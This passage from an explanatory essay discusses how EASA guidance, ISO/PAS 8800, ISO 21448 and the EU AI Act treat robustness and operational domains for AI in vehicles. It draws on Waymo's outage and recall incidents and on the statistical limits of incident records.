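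The available evidence doesn't support blaming large pretrained models for any of these incidents. Waymo said in December 2025 that its driving software includes a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini and meant for rare and complex scenes. But its accounts of the outage don't mention that model, and neither do the two recall reports, which leave the cause field blank. The incidents are evidence about fallbacks and open-ended inputs, which a foundation-model component would also have to handle.

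### What the rules for AI ask for

Three sets of rules deal with AI more specifically than California's permit does, but they don't set a radius either. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles, dates from December 2024. Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding and requires "high-risk" systems to be accurate and robust. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The article doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors.

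All three depend on a description of where the system will work. EASA's is the most demanding. In its 2024 concept paper, on which the proposal builds, EASA asks developers to describe the operational design domain by the ranges and distribution of its parameters. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the safety argument has to cover a specified input space. The AI Act starts from the system's intended purpose, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it.

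EASA's concept paper also comes closest to specifying a radius, in its provisions for inputs that leave the domain. It calls for monitoring inputs in use against both the ranges and the distribution, and warning the user when they deviate. The developer must choose a measure of deviation and a limit, which is much like choosing $D$ and $\rho$. But the paper does not require proof of a failure rate for every distribution within that limit. It separately calls for quantified bounds on how well a model generalizes. Standard generalization bounds, like ordinary conformal prediction, allow for no distribution shift, so their radius is zero.

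For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 is used alongside an older standard, ISO 21448, under which engineers try to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios. Waymo's closures became known hazards as its cars encountered them. ISO 21448 provides a process for finding unknown hazards, but no process can determine how many remain. Under Article 15, systems should be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those arising in their environment, and backups and fail-safe plans are suggested ways to achieve this. Waymo had a backup in December that worked until too many cars needed it, and Article 15 doesn't specify how large an event a backup must withstand.

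These rules are hard to apply to large pretrained models. In its concept paper, EASA asks a developer who reuses a supplier's trained model to analyze the functions the product doesn't need and prepare to deactivate them. This makes sense for a model that detects 80 kinds of object when the product needs five. A vision-language model that answers any typed question has no fixed list of functions, so the nearest equivalent to deactivating some of them is a filter that allows only a few questions and answers.

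Since August 2025, separate articles of the AI Act have required providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them some documentation, including the type and origin of the training data. The delivery robot's developers could learn from it that the images came from the web, but probably not how many showed a snowy sidewalk from knee height. They would still be responsible for the robustness of the finished system.

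### Limits of an operating record

Operators decide where and when their vehicles drive, so a falling number of incidents doesn't necessarily mean better software. Waymo's cars avoided the riskiest roads after the flood and stayed off California's freeways after the November incidents. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the freeway restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Expansion has the opposite effect on incident numbers. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities facing new situations they have no script for.

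Reporting rules also determine which events people can count. California counts a stoppage only if it lasts at least two minutes, so a car that blocks an ambulance for 90 seconds is left out. San Francisco's transport agency considers its own figures a serious undercount, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork on the evening of the outage. Waymo volunteered its totals for the outage but claims confidentiality for the details of its regular stoppage reports, so the city can't see where or for how long the cars stopped. The city is even less likely to learn about a car that misread a dark junction but happened to meet no traffic.

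Even complete reporting would leave wide uncertainty about rare failures. If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a certain kind of failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of that failure is about three per 100 million miles. At four million miles a week, Waymo's pace in February 2026, that limit would allow one failure roughly every eight weeks. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that future miles resemble past ones.

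For predicting how bad a citywide disruption could be, the number of earlier disruptions matters more than the number of miles driven. By the ranking argument, 95% confidence that the next disruption will be no worse than the worst so far requires 19 comparable earlier ones. San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to test them in tabletop exercises and, where a city asks, on the road. These tests could reveal an overloaded hotline before it delays an ambulance, but only in the kinds of emergency that planners think to rehearse.
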